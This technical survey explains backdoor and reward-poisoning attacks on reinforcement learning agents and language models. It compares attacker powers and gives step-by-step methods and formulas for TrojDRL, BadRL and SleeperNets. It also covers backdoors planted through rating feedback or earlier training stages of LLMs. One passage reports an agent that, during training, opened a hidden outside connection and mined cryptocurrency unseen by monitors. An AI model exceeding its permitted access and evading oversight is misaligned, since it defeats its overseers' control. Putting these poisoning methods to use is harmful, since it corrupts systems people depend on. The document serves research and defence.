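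"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe some of these attackers. The attacker in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) knows everything about the problem, including the random noise in each reward. This is a sensible assumption when designing a defence to survive the worst case. The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) doesn't know the learner's algorithm but knows how fast its regret grows.

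Budgets can also limit either the number of false rewards or their total size. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) makes this distinction. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed the number, so limiting the number limits both. Without such a range, a limit on the number, such as a poisoning rate, doesn't limit the total. Xu, Kumar and Abernethy count altered rounds, whereas Liu and Shroff add up the size of the changes, so the two amounts are in different units, although both grow like log T.

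All three attacks below are weak in the sense of permissions, but only the observation-free attack is also weak in the sense of timing.

| Attack | Can change | Sets the reward | Knows | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues' weak attack | observations and rewards | after the action | the agent's actions, but not its network | few steps; false rewards stay within the normal range |
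| Liu and Shroff's ACE | rewards | after the pick | picks and true rewards, but not the algorithm | total size grows like log T; no limit on a single change |
| Xu, Kumar and Abernethy's observation-free attack | rewards | before the pick | the algorithm and, in the basic version, the arms' means | number of rounds grows like log T against UCB; rewards stay between 0 and 1 |

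## Why researchers assume a weak attacker

Researchers give three reasons for assuming that an attacker cannot change the agent's actions. First, someone who supplies a training environment controls the observations and rewards it returns but does not control the agent. Second, replaced actions are easier to notice than false observations and rewards. Third, an attack that needs fewer powers threatens more systems.

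### Who is in a position to be weak

Kiourti and colleagues place the weak attacker in the environment and the strong one at a service provider, to whom a client without the means to train an agent hands the whole job. The argument from realism has three premises:

1. The client runs the agent and its learning algorithm.
2. The environment produces the observations and rewards, so whoever controls it can falsify both.
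3. The agent chooses its actions on the client's side, so whoever controls the environment cannot replace them.

The third premise is true only of the action the agent chooses, not the one that is executed. The second is false for robotics simulators that leave the reward to the client's code, such as MuJoCo and PyBullet. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the owners of these simulators cannot even read the reward, so they cannot tell which of the agent's actions led to high rewards.

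Attackers in other positions can often change the actions too. Liu and Lai describe one who sits between a self-driving system and its environment and changes the braking signal without breaking in at either end. Rangi and colleagues give the example of poachers who could falsify both the rewards and the executed actions of drones learning to patrol a conservation area.

| Attacker's position | Observations | Rewards | Actions |
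|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies an environment that calculates the reward | yes | yes | executed |
| Supplies a simulator, while the client calculates the reward | yes | no | executed |
| Intercepts traffic between agent and environment | yes | if they cross the link | executed |
| Controls the training machine | yes | yes | executed and recorded |
| Uses the agent and rates what it does | only their own input | yes | no |

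Only the user in the last row is weak because of their position. The others would have to leave the actions alone by choice.

### The dispute over access

An attack can need few permissions and still be hard to carry out. SleeperNets, for example, does not change the agent's actions, but it requires an outer-loop attacker, who alters the record of an episode after it ends and so has to operate on the client's side. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that this takes direct control of the client's training process.

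Researchers defend the assumption in two ways. They argue that an outer-loop attacker needs no additional access, because inner-loop attackers, who alter data while the episode is running, also need access to the training system. They also argue that break-ins are common, citing 5,175 breaches from Verizon's 2024 report.

The claim of equal access is right only if the client calculates the reward. If the environment calculates it, the environment's supplier can carry out TrojDRL's whole weak attack from inside the environment. The breach count is weak evidence because it covers break-ins in general, not specifically those on machines that train agents. An intruder on such a machine could usually rewrite the recorded actions as well.

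The three researchers who wrote SleeperNets have since criticized this assumption. In the simulator study, written with Wo Wei Lin, they say that outer-loop attacks often require malware with access to the training machine's memory, and they call such assumptions unrealistically invasive. Daze, which they propose as a more realistic alternative, doesn't use rewards at all and interferes with executed actions instead, so it does not assume a weak attacker.

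Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that even access to the training process is too much to assume. They say the attackers in earlier work would have to infiltrate a secure system, work out how private code operates and write attack scripts that nobody notices. Vyas and colleagues propose two backdoors that enter through the public code and models developers use to build their agents.

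TrojanentRL is a malicious version of the rollout buffer, the component that stores fresh experience before each update. A developer installs it along with an ordinary software library. When a white pixel appears in the corner of the image, it alters observations and rewards. Training a new network from scratch doesn't remove the backdoor, because the new network learns from the same buffer. Attackers have already used this route to get a malicious package into the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

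A malicious buffer removes the need for a break-in, but the agent still learns from falsified data during training. Vyas and colleagues compare the result to TrojDRL's weak targeted attack. The buffer could probably serve an outer-loop attacker too, since it holds a run of past steps before the agent learns from them. It also holds the recorded actions, so an attacker who leaves those unchanged is again weak only by choice.

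Their other attack, InfrectroRL, starts after training. The attacker picks one neuron in each layer of the trained network and adjusts the weights so that the trigger activates this chain of neurons, which forces the target action. This takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training data. The attacker can then upload the altered model to a public repository under a name similar to the original's. An InfrectroRL attacker edits the network's parameters directly instead of falsifying observations, rewards or actions during training. Kiourti and colleagues rule out such edits for both of their attackers.

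On six Atari games, InfrectroRL's success rate was at least 99.25%, and the agents kept 85% to 100% of their normal performance. TrojanentRL's success rate ranged from 23% to 100%, close to TrojDRL's in the same tests. InfrectroRL's lead over TrojDRL may be partly due to how Vyas and colleagues set up the older attack. On Breakout, they measured a success rate of 26.9% for TrojDRL, but the rate was 99.8% in the SleeperNets experiments, even though the version tested there could not change actions.

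*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar attack on language models, in which the attacker has no access to the reinforcement learning data, rewards or training code. Instead, the attacker poisons an earlier stage of training with examples in which the model forwards the user's question to a server the attacker runs. Before reinforcement learning, the model does this at most 0.2% of the time. But the server returns correct answers, so responses that use it earn higher rewards, and unpoisoned reinforcement learning makes the model use it more often.

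In tests on Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose to 40–98% on prompts like those in training and to 13–30% on unfamiliar ones. The attack works only if the model has internet access during training and the early poisoning is strong enough. When only 2% of the earlier examples were poisoned, 600 steps of reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

### Is it stealthier to leave actions alone?

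The stealth argument assumes that the client trains the agent in-house and can therefore watch the process. If the client would notice replaced actions most easily, a careful attacker will falsify only observations and rewards. Kiourti and colleagues make the first part of this argument, writing that stealth becomes "paramount" for their weak attacker. Rathbun and colleagues make the second part in the SleeperNets study, where they state that attacks on actions are easier to detect but cite no measurement for this.

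Their experiments measure stealth by benign return, but an agent can perform perfectly after training on data that would have looked suspicious to anyone who checked.

Replacing actions is probably risky for an attacker, because a client who logs every action the policy chooses can compare the log with the actions the environment executed or the agent learned from. A single mismatch is enough to reveal the attack. Without such a log, replacements are hard to see because agents in training act partly at random. In TrojDRL's smallest strong attack, the attacker forced the target action on about 10,000 of 80 million steps, or 0.0125%. An agent that already took that action 5% of the time would appear to take it about 5.01% of the time.

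A client who has the reward function and can recalculate the rewards can check them just as exactly. Even a client who can't do this may notice values that are far too large. Rathbun and colleagues concede that SleeperNets' false rewards can grow without limit and that a scan for outliers might find them.

Evidence from bandits also suggests that false rewards are not naturally stealthy. In *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2024) found that a simple statistical test easily detects most existing reward-poisoning attacks. These attacks lower the rewards of every arm except the target, so those arms' later averages are inconsistent with their earlier ones. Against two common algorithms, an attacker can sometimes avoid detection, but this depends partly on the learner's first reward, which nobody controls.

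The client may not be watching, in which case it might miss replaced actions too. Lai and colleagues say that developers largely fail to monitor what language models do during reinforcement learning. They cite ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, which opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during training and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's training monitors missed this, and only firewall alerts revealed it.

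### What results against one attacker imply about others

An attack that succeeds without control of actions also succeeds for any attacker who has the same powers and can change actions as well, because the stronger attacker can copy it. A defence that stops every attack by the stronger attacker also stops every attack by the weaker one. Researchers therefore have reason to assume few powers when they design attacks and many when they design defences.

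SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate on all six of its test tasks without changing an action. Anyone with the same access and the same freedom to set rewards could do as well on those tasks, whether or not they could also change actions. But the result doesn't extend to a simulator owner who can't change the rewards, or to an attacker who must keep false rewards within the normal range. An attacker who gives up control of actions but gains unlimited control of rewards is therefore not simply weaker. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues call the assumption of arbitrarily large false rewards unrealistic.

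Research on robust bandits applies this reasoning to the timing of attacks. Xu and colleagues design their defence against the late attacker, whom they consider more realistic, and it therefore also protects against the early attacker.

The protection increases regret because the learner has to explore more. If the learner is built to withstand a total corruption of C, its regret over T rounds with N arms is at most about √(NT ln N) + NC, ignoring constants.

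If the learner doesn't know how much corruption to expect, Xu and colleagues set C to √(T ln N / N). For ten arms and a million rounds, C is about 480 and each of the two terms in the regret bound is about 4,800, so the defence roughly doubles the bound even if nobody attacks.

### Chatbot users as weak attackers

In practice, people who rate a chatbot's answers have about the same control as a weak attacker. If the language model is the agent, the prompt is its observation, the response is its action and the rating serves as its reward. The user writes the prompt and gives the rating, but the model writes the response.

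Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether such a user could teach a model something false about an invented animal called a wag. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to reply either that wags live in the African jungle or that no such species exists. The attacker then upvotes the false reply. The main difficulty for an attacker with no control over actions is that they can't reward a reply the model never gives, and the coin flip gets around this. With such prompts, Qwen 2.5-7B produced the false reply 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B 68%.

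They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 simulated user interactions, of which 200 came from the attacker. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Afterwards they asked the model about wags in multiple-choice questions, without the coin flip. It chose the false answer 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. When the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?", the figure was 65%. It was 97% when the attacker could also write the responses. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

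The restriction weakened the attack far more when the model had to answer in its own words. The attacker who wrote the responses still succeeded 93% of the time, but the one who didn't had little effect with the same amount of data. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 interactions were poisoned, only 16% of the answers were false.

Getting the model to write insecure code was easier. With the original 200 poisoned interactions, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a tendency the model already has is easier than overturning factual claims it has learned.

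The number of poisoned interactions mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned interactions among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a multiple-choice success rate of 73%, compared with 34% without an attack. The training method may matter too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Hillel and colleagues report success rates of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers, though they call the two methods' effects comparable. Both methods train on stored feedback, so these experiments resemble offline reinforcement learning more than learning while acting.

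Other attackers of language models have different permissions. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only flip the labels on existing comparisons from those who can add their own responses and comparisons. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with about 200 poisoned prompts, without changing the program that calculates the rewards.

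*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies nearly the reverse of Hillel and colleagues' attacker. Several computers train copies of a model together and share their responses. A malicious participant can write its own responses but can't change how the others score them. The attacker submits correct solutions to maths problems with an unwanted phrase added. The scoring rule checks only the format and the final answer, so the phrase earns full reward along with the solution. With one malicious participant in four, the honest models included the phrase in almost all their answers after about 40 rounds of training.

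## Planting a backdoor without control of actions

When the trigger is on the screen, TrojDRL's weak attack rewards the agent for the target action and penalises it for any other. The agent then learns the backdoor from its rewards, as it learns the game.

### The attack step by step

Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents that were learning to play Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm. Their attacker poisons steps at regular intervals, about one in 4,000. At each of these steps:

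1. The game produces a screen, and the attacker draws a grey square in its top left corner.
2. The agent chooses an action based on the altered screen, and its critic estimates the value of that screen.
3. The attacker leaves the action alone, and the game carries it out.
4. The attacker replaces the game's reward with +1 if the agent chose the target action and −1 if it chose any other.
5. The agent calculates its returns and advantages from the false reward and updates both networks.

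The attacker has to draw the square before knowing what the agent will do and can't remove it if the agent chooses the wrong action. This doesn't matter, because the attack also needs examples of wrong actions that earn a low reward. (Anyone who reimplements the attack should follow the paper's prose here. Its pseudocode changes the reward only after the target action, so the −1 would never apply.)

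### Why the bonus needs a penalty

In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. It has four actions: move left, move right, stay still and fire the ball. Suppose the target action is to stay still, and the agent currently chooses each action a quarter of the time when it sees the grey square. Assume the rest of the game is worth the same whichever action it takes, so only the immediate reward counts.

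A marked screen then has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. The advantage of staying still is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and the advantage of each other action is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. Policy networks usually give each action a score and make its probability proportional to e raised to that score. With such a network, one average update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of staying still from 25% to 35%.

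If the attacker pays the bonus but leaves out the penalty, the advantages depend on what the game itself pays for the other actions.

| Rewards on marked screens | Advantage of staying still | Advantage of each other action |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for staying still, −1 for the others | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 for staying still, the others earn a real 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| +1 for staying still, the others earn a real 1 | 0 | 0 |
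| Attacker forces the agent to stay still every time and pays +1 | 0 | no data |

If the real rewards are 0, the bonus still works, but the training signal is half as strong. The agent learns nothing from the bonus when other actions earn just as much. The bonus also stops working if the agent only ever takes the target action on marked screens, because the critic learns to predict a reward of 1 there, so a reward of 1 is no better than predicted. Kiourti and colleagues make this last argument, saying that if marked screens have a high value, every action on them looks good.

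In the paper's test on Breakout, an attack that used only the bonus failed. The paper doesn't say whether that attacker could force actions. If it could, the last row of the table would explain the failure. A weak attacker would more often be in the second row's situation, where the bonus alone should have some effect.

The example leaves out future rewards. If the agent misses the ball by staying still, it also loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards, and the difference of 2 between the bonus and the penalty may not make up for that.

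### Waiting for the agent to try the target action

The strong attacker can override the agent's choices. In the preprint, Kiourti and colleagues force the target action on half of the poisoned steps, with a reward of +1, and some other action on the rest, with a reward of −1. The weak attacker can reward the target action only when the agent happens to choose it. The chatbot attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* got around this exploration problem by asking for a coin flip, but an Atari agent can't take such requests.

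If the agent chooses the target action with probability p, a weak attacker who poisons N steps gives the bonus pN times on average. The agent also learns less per poisoned step when the target action is rare. Under the assumptions of the Breakout example, the target action's advantage is 2(1 − p), and each poisoned step raises the action's score by 2p(1 − p) on average. In the strong attack, the rewards on marked screens average 0, so the advantages are always +1 and −1, and the average rise is 0.5 for any p.

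| Probability of the target action | Bonuses in 20,000 poisoned steps, weak | Same, strong | Average rise in score per poisoned step, weak | Same, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 200 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Control of actions makes each poisoned step a third more effective when the agent picks the target action on 25% of marked screens, and 25 times as effective when it picks it on 1%. In the 1% case, the weak attacker penalizes the other 99% of steps, but these penalties help little because the critic has learned to predict −1 on marked screens and no longer scores it as worse than expected.

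The penalties are more useful at the start. Before the critic has learned what the grey square means, a reward of −1 is lower than the critic predicts, so the agent's habitual action becomes less likely and all its other actions, including the target, become more likely. Each bonus then makes the next one come sooner, so the figure of 200 applies only if p stays at 1%. A small budget is the main risk for a weak attacker. With 100 poisoned steps and a p of 1%, there is a 37% chance that the agent never tries the target action.

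Atari games are an easy case because they have few actions, with four in Breakout and nine in Crazy Climber. The problem is far worse for robots, whose actions are continuous. Suppose a robot has three motors, each with a setting between −1 and 1, and the attacker accepts any setting within 0.1 of the target. A robot that picks settings at random gets all three right once in 1,000 tries, or about 20 bonuses in 20,000 poisoned steps. With six motors, the odds fall to one in a million, and the attacker will probably never give a bonus. Kiourti and colleagues did not test continuous actions.

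### What happened on Atari

Kiourti and colleagues report a success rate of 99% to 100% for the strong and weak targeted attacks as a group, so readers can't tell from it which of the two did better.

Time to failure is a better comparison. Kiourti and colleagues started from a random point in a game, added the trigger to every screen and counted the screens until the agent lost a life. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

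| Game | Strong attack | Weak attack | No backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 (15) | 27 (22) | 822 (300) |
| Qbert | 34 (26) | 35 (19) | 570 (202) |
| Seaquest | 33 (6) | 40 (4) | 274 (128) |
| Space Invaders | 75 (94) | 140 (93) | 221 (257) |
| Crazy Climber | 423 (480) | 483 (450) | 664 (479) |

The weak attack clearly works. In Breakout, about 20 screens pass between one hit of the ball and the next, so with the trigger present, agents with either backdoor usually miss the next ball or the one after. The preprint also reports that without the trigger, Breakout agents survived an average of 621 screens with the weak backdoor, 660 with the strong one and 613 with none. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 364 to 472.

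Whether the strong attack does more damage is harder to judge. It was faster in all five games, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if the two attacks were equally fast. But most of the differences are small compared with the spread in the results. By the usual formula, an experimenter would need about 600 trials of each attack for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Breakout, and more than 900 in Crazy Climber. About 30 would be enough in Space Invaders and fewer than 10 in Seaquest, where the difference is only seven screens but the results varied little. Kiourti and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran. The spread also comes from different starting points within a game, so it doesn't show how much the averages would change if they trained the agents again.

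The figures therefore support the claim that a weak attacker can do serious damage. They also suggest that a strong attacker has a small advantage, but they are too noisy to measure it or rule it out.

In Crazy Climber, even the unpoisoned agent often lost a life quickly, so time to failure is a poor measure of the backdoor's effect, and the score is a better one. The unpoisoned agent gained 13,870 points on average before losing a life, and both poisoned agents gained none. In Qbert, the agent with the weak backdoor gained 658 points before failing, compared with 70 for the strong one and 7,890 for the unpoisoned agent. The standard deviation for the weak attack was 1,176, so the difference between the two attacks is also uncertain.

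### When the attack failed

The timing of the poisoning affected whether the attack worked. On Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues poisoned the first, middle or last 20,000 training states, and all three attacks failed. The attack succeeded when they spread the same number of poisoned states evenly over training.

They don't explain the failures, but a block of 20,000 states is very short. A full training run took about 2.4 hours, so the agent would have passed through the block in about two seconds. If the block comes early, nearly 80 million clean states follow it, and the agent can forget what it learned about the trigger. If it comes at the end of training, the agent has settled habits and only a few updates left in which to change them. By then the agent also seldom tries a bad action, which makes the attack harder still for a weak attacker.

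When Kiourti and colleagues increased the poisoning to a million states, or 1.25%, the agent failed to learn Breakout at all. Smaller triggers also required more poisoned states.

### Why the untargeted attack needs control of actions

The untargeted attack, which aims to make the agent play randomly, took 80,000 to 320,000 poisoned states, depending on the game. On each marked screen, the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and gives a reward of +1. The experiments include no weak version of this attack because it requires control of the agent's actions.

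A weak attacker can't get the same result by giving a reward of +1 for whatever the agent chooses. Suppose the agent moves right 70% of the time. The strong attacker makes it move right in only 25% of the poisoned steps, so the other actions receive more than their usual share of the rewards and become more likely. If the attacker can't replace actions, moving right still receives 70% of the rewards, every action has an advantage of zero, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change on average. A weak attacker would need a different rule, such as penalising the agent's most frequent action, but Kiourti and colleagues didn't test one.

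### BadRL: fewer steps, better chosen

TrojDRL's schedule is fixed before training starts, so the attacker spends much of the budget on screens where the target action would do little harm. Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, choose the moments more carefully. For each state they calculate an attack value:

attack value(s) = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, target action)

Q\* is the return the agent can expect if it plays perfectly after a given action. The attacker estimates it beforehand in a simulator of the task. In Breakout, suppose the best action is to move right and the target action is to stay still. If the ball is far away, the paddle can stay still briefly and still reach it, so the attack value is low. If the ball is about to land, staying still loses a life, so the attack value is high. BadRL poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest so far.

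BadRL also adjusts the trigger so that learning from marked screens changes the network in much the same way as learning from clean ones. Cui and colleagues reason that ordinary training then helps preserve the backdoor instead of erasing it. The false reward is either the smallest positive reward in the task or its negative. In the main version, the attacker forces the target action on every other poisoned time step and another action on the rest.

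They also tested a weak version, which leaves the agent's actions alone, and a strong version without the adjusted trigger. The table gives the results on Breakout, averaged over five training runs. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by the benign return as a share of an unpoisoned agent's.

| Poisoning rate | Control of actions, adjusted trigger | No control of actions, adjusted trigger | Control of actions, ordinary trigger |
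|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100%; 24% | 100%; 53% | 100%; 0.2% |
| 0.03% | 100%; 97% | 82%; 96% | 93%; 84% |
| 0.003% | 100%; 100% | 88%; 99% | 4%; 98% |

At the two lower rates, giving up control of actions lowered the attacker's success rate by 18 and 12 percentage points. The weak version's standard deviations were 8 and 7 points, so the drop is probably real, but the apparent improvement from 82% to 88% at the lower rate could be noise. Cui and colleagues attribute the drop to less efficient updates of the target action's advantage, which is consistent with the exploration problem. Their choice of states should make that problem worse. The target action is most harmful in the states with the highest attack values, so an agent that has learned the game seldom chooses it there.

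At the lowest poisoning rate, the trigger mattered much more than control of actions. A weak attacker with an adjusted trigger succeeded 88% of the time, while a strong attacker with an ordinary trigger succeeded only 4% of the time. Lacking control of actions had little effect on the damage. With the trigger present, the agent lost 85% of its normal performance under the strong attack and 79% under the weak one.

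At a budget of 0.3%, every version ruined the agent's ordinary play, though the weak version did less damage than either strong one. The weak version's 100% success rate at this budget is doubtful, because Cui and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 15 points, and a rate that can't exceed 100% can average 100% only if it never varies.

Cui and colleagues also ran TrojDRL with these very small budgets. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, about an eighth of the rate in the original experiments, its success rate was still 99% on Pong but only 27% on Breakout, where choosing among the four actions at random would give 25%.

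### Attacks from 2025 that still force actions

Two attacks from 2025 went back to changing actions. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the observations, rewards and recorded actions in the agent's replay buffer. The paper describes changing the actions as crucial when actions are continuous, because the agent otherwise tries the target action too rarely for the attack to work.

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the executed action. On some of the poisoned steps, the attacker replaces the agent's chosen action with the target action, which is then executed in the environment and recorded in the training data. The attacker gives the target action a large bonus, such as the highest reward the agent received before the attack began, and leaves the rewards for other actions unchanged. Even without a penalty for other actions, the agent can compare the bonus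 with their usual rewards, because it chooses its own actions on the other poisoned steps.

Both attacks begin only after the agent has had time to learn its task. When Li and colleagues poisoned a simulated hopping robot from the start of training, it learned the backdoor quickly but hardly learned to hop. They therefore compare the agent's recent scores with earlier ones and start the attack when a statistical test finds no further improvement. Waiting this long would probably hinder a weak attacker, who can't force the agent to take the target action, because an agent that has mastered its task rarely experiments with bad actions.

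On the hopping robot, trained with PPO, TooBadRL reached a success rate of 98% and kept 94% of normal performance. TrojDRL's success rate was 99%, but the robot kept only 61% of its performance. These results don't show how much forcing actions contributed, because TooBadRL also optimises which sensor reading carries the trigger and what value it takes.

The size of the false reward was also hard to choose. Ma and colleagues tried different fixed rewards in TrojDRL on 38 backdoors across six tasks, and no single value worked for all of them. Larger rewards made the backdoor more reliable but harmed the agent's ordinary performance.

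## Fitting the false reward to the future

Ma and colleagues found no fixed reward that worked for all their backdoors, and Rathbun and colleagues had already proved in the SleeperNets study that no fixed reward can work on every task. Rathbun and colleagues call the usual method static reward poisoning. In every state where the trigger is present, the attacker replaces the reward with c if the agent takes the target action and −c if it takes any other. TrojDRL uses c = 1. But an action's value is its reward plus all the reward the agent expects afterwards, and static poisoning doesn't account for that later reward.

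### When later rewards outweigh the bonus

The proof uses two small tasks. In one, the agent makes a single decision. The target action ends the episode with no reward, while the other action leads to a state where the agent earns c at every step forever. The real reward is the same size as the attacker's bonus because Rathbun and colleagues design the task after the attacker has chosen c.

If the trigger is present at the start, the target action earns the bonus and nothing more. The other action costs c immediately and then earns c at every later step:

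Q(δ(start), target) = c

Q(δ(start), other) = −c + γc + γ²c + … = −c + γc/(1 − γ)

When γ is 0.9, the other action is worth 8c, eight times as much as the target action. The target action loses whenever γ is above 2/3. (The paper's appendix puts the threshold at 1/2 because its sum doesn't discount the first reward after the start, but the conclusion is the same.)

Static poisoning may still work on a particular task. If the real reward is 1 per step and the attacker knows this, a bonus above 4.5 is enough when γ is 0.9 and triggers are rare. When γ is 0.99, the bonus must be about 50. Larger bonuses also partly offset their own effect, because an agent that survives will meet the trigger again and collect more of them. At that γ, the bonus has to exceed 65 if the attacker poisons 0.5% of steps, and no bonus is large enough above about 2%.

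### When the bonus distorts normal behaviour

In the other task, the agent chooses between a short path through two states and a long path through three. Both paths give a reward of c at the last step. Without an attack, the short path is better because the agent discounts its reward less.

Now suppose the attacker adds the trigger to a share β of steps, and the agent has learned to take the target action when it sees it. Each triggered step then pays c, and the long path has one more step at which this can happen:

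Q(start, short) = γβc + γ²c

Q(start, long) = γβc + γ²βc + γ³c

The last step gives a reward of c with or without the trigger, so β doesn't appear in the final terms. With γ = 0.99, β = 2% and c = 1, the short path is worth 1.000 and the long one 1.010, compared with 0.980 and 0.970 without the attack. The agent therefore takes the long path even when it sees no trigger. This happens whenever γ is greater than 1 − β.

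The agent loses only 1% of its normal return here, but a bonus that is large compared with the real rewards can cause the same distortion at lower poisoning rates. If the real reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the attacker poisons 0.5% of steps, any bonus above about 2 makes the long path look better. With the same settings, the attacker needs a bonus above 65 to make the agent give up a lifetime of rewards. No fixed bonus works on a task that includes both decisions.

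In the SleeperNets experiments, TrojDRL's weak attack had both problems on a simulated car-racing task. With a bonus of 5, the agent kept 96.2% of its normal return, but the attack success rate was 18.1%. Doubling the bonus to 10 produced the 73.0% success rate and 26.6% return mentioned earlier.

### Cancelling the future

Rathbun and colleagues propose dynamic reward poisoning, which sets the false reward according to the future reward the agent expects. In a triggered state, the attacker gives 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state, s′:

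false reward = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The term 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 if it didn't. When the learning algorithm adds the value of the next state to this reward, the future cancels:

Q(δ(s), a) = false reward + γV(s′)

= 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′)

= 1[a = a⁺]

In every triggered state, the target action now has a value of 1 and every other action has a value of 0, regardless of how far-sighted the agent is or how much harm the target action does. The value of a triggered state, V(δ(s)), is the probability that the agent takes the target action there.

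This would disturb the agent's normal behaviour if the attacker did nothing else. A normal action that leads to a state worth 10 would sometimes appear to lead to one worth 1 or less. The agent would learn roughly as though each step had a probability β of cutting off its future. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a γ of 0.99 would act like one of 0.985, and the agent would look about 67 steps ahead instead of 100.

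The attacker therefore also corrects the reward for the normal step just before the trigger. If s is the normal state and s′ is the next state as it would look without the trigger, the corrected reward is

false reward = R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′)

The agent then arrives in the triggered state, so the algorithm adds γV(δ(s′)):

false reward + γV(δ(s′)) = R(s, a, s′) − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′) + γV(δ(s′))

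= R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

This is what the step would have been worth without the attack. Values in normal states therefore satisfy the same equation as in the original task, and that equation has only one solution. If there were two solutions, the difference between them in any state would be γ times the average difference in the states that follow. The largest difference would then be at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it must be zero.

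In the driving example from earlier, γ is 0.9. The attacker wants the car to turn right when the trigger is present, but the agent goes forward.

| Step | Real reward | Reward in the data | Return without the attack | Return with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the trigger | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Trigger present, agent goes forward | 1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |
| Just after the trigger | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

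If the agent had turned right instead, the episode would have ended with no future to subtract, and the return would have been 1. Turning right therefore beats going forward by 1 to 0. Under TrojDRL's fixed rewards, going forward won by 8 to 1. (Anyone who reimplements the attack should use the equations above. In the paper's pseudocode, the correction subtracts only the false reward at the triggered step, not the triggered state's whole value. In this example it would raise the return just before the trigger from 10 to 18.1.)

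### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the poisoned task, which is the original task with these false rewards and triggers added:

1. A policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there.
2. A policy is optimal in the normal states of the poisoned task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An agent that solves the poisoned task perfectly therefore has the backdoor and loses no performance in ordinary use. The proofs assume that triggered observations never occur naturally and that each one corresponds to exactly one normal observation. They also assume that the attacker knows the exact value of the agent's current policy in every state and can set rewards of any size.

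The theorems describe optimal policies, and a real training run may not find one. Training stops after a limited time, and a neural network may apply what it learns about triggered observations to normal ones. Dynamic poisoning also does not solve the exploration problem, since it makes the target action the best one without making the agent try it.

### Why the attacker waits for the episode to end

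An attacker doesn't normally know V, so SleeperNets estimates it from the rewards the agent actually earned:

1. The agent plays an episode without interference.
2. The attacker chooses a share β of the steps at random.
3. For each chosen step t, the attacker estimates the value of the next state by adding up the rewards that followed: rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …
4. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and sets the reward to c or −c, minus α times γ times this estimate.
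5. The attacker corrects the reward one step earlier.
6. The agent learns from the altered record.

The setting α controls how much of the future return the attacker subtracts. At 1 the attacker subtracts all of it, and at 0 the triggered step gets a fixed reward. Lower values weaken the attack but keep the false rewards smaller, which may make it easier for a neural network to generalise from them. The estimate of future return from a single episode is noisy but correct on average. PPO makes similar estimates for its own updates.

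Only an outer-loop attacker can use this method. An inner-loop attacker has to set the false reward as soon as the agent acts, before the later rewards exist. They also have to correct the reward that precedes the trigger without knowing how the agent will respond to the trigger. An inner-loop attacker could train a separate network to predict future rewards, as BadRL's attacker does, but that would require access to the task, and the predictions would go out of date as the agent improved.

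An outer-loop attack is also harder to notice during training, because the agent never sees the trigger while it is playing. A car that has learned to swerve at the trigger doesn't swerve during training, so the developer sees no unexplained crashes. In TrojDRL's weak attack, the agent sees the trigger during play and acts on it, so a working backdoor shows up in the training scores.

Waiting could also help with exploration, because the attacker can see where the agent happened to take the target action and add the trigger to those steps afterwards. SleeperNets instead chooses its steps at random.

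### SleeperNets against a fixed bonus

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL-W, their name for the version of TrojDRL that does not change the agent's actions. They trained agents with PPO on six tasks and gave both attacks the same trigger and limit on the poisoning rate. The limit was 0.03% for the two Atari games, 0.5% for the three driving tasks and 0.005% for a bitcoin-trading task. The table shows averages over three training runs.

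| Task | Target action | SleeperNets: success rate | SleeperNets: benign return | TrojDRL-W: success rate | TrojDRL-W: benign return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | merge right | 100% | 99.0% | 57.2% | 91.4% |
| Car Racing | turn right | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
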